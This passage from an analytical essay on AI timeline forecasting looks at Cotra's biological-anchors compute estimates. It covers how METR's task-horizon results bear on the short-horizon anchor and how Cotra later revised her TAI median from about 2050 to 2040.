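The threshold also depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. At Hernandez and Brown's rate, developers have reached only 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020 terms, so the absence of TAI casts doubt on less of the distribution. At the sixfold rate, they have reached 2 × 10³¹, slightly above the median for the short-horizon anchor. Anyone who uses the faster rate to argue for early dates also has to accept that developers have passed a wider range of possible requirements without producing TAI.

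None of this is evidence against undiscovered methods. Byrnes's brain-based estimate of 10²³ FLOP assumes a learning algorithm that researchers do not have, so the failure of much larger runs with other algorithms is little evidence against it.

### What longer tasks suggest about horizon length

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported in May that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

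Astral Codex Ten concludes from results like this that Cotra's anchors for horizons of seconds, hours and years were all off by at least an order of magnitude. A horizon of years seems too long, because people can divide most projects into parts that take less than a year. For example, an employee who leaves an AI company after eight months may still have done valuable work.

But a model might learn to do long tasks from training signals that each cover only a little experience, and the limits on available compute suggest that this has happened. GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, mostly on predicting the next token. Training it on the same number of data points, but with each lasting 16 hours instead of one second, would take about 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP of physical compute, which is 2,400 times as much as the largest known training run used.

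If a model of GPT-4's size were trained with as much compute as Grok 4, its average data point could last only about 24 seconds. This is within Cotra's short-horizon range of one second to 17 minutes. Developers may well have included some long tasks in later training, but these can have been only a tiny share of the data.

METR's results therefore make the short-horizon anchor more plausible. That anchor's median is about 10³¹ FLOP, roughly ten times the effective compute available in late 2026. Developers would reach it in late 2027 if effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year.

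The long-horizon anchor may still be right. METR's tasks come mostly from software and research engineering, and a computer can score many of them. Running a company or choosing a research direction gives much slower and less certain feedback. A model that completes a 16-hour programming task could still need a lot of long-horizon experience before it does those things well.

### Cotra's own revisions

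In August 2022 Cotra moved her median for TAI from about 2050 to about 2040. She raised her probability of TAI by 2036 to 35%, up from what she described as roughly 15% and close to the 45% in her most aggressive scenario of 2020. She gave a 15% chance of TAI by 2030.

She changed several assumptions, not simply the rate of algorithmic progress. She lowered her bar for TAI, since AI that could automate AI research might soon lead to everything else. She was also more willing to believe that short-horizon training would be enough, and she gave more weight to AI speeding up research and attracting investment. She said most of the change came from thinking and talking with other people, not from events.

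Those revisions reduced the compute requirement or added feedback, but most of the error in her original forecast was in how fast algorithms would improve. Her new median was closer to the dates many forecasters now give, but largely for different reasons. Accepting her changes and also correcting the rate of algorithmic progress gives an earlier date than either change alone, as in the 2025 rerun of Davidson's model.

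The revisions are also relevant to Yudkowsky's suspicion that forecasters adjust their inputs until the answer sounds reasonable. Cotra's model clearly had enough flexible inputs to allow this, since she later found several defensible ways to bring the date forward. But she had only one close study of algorithmic progress to work from, and even the rate in that study was far too slow. The evidence published by 2020 is enough to explain most of her error about algorithms without assuming bias.

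In a November 2023 discussion with Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, Cotra gave a median of 13 years, or 2036, for AI able to do nearly all jobs that people can do remotely. That milestone differs from TAI, so the four-year gap between 2036 and her earlier TAI forecast of 2040 doesn't precisely measure how much her views had changed.
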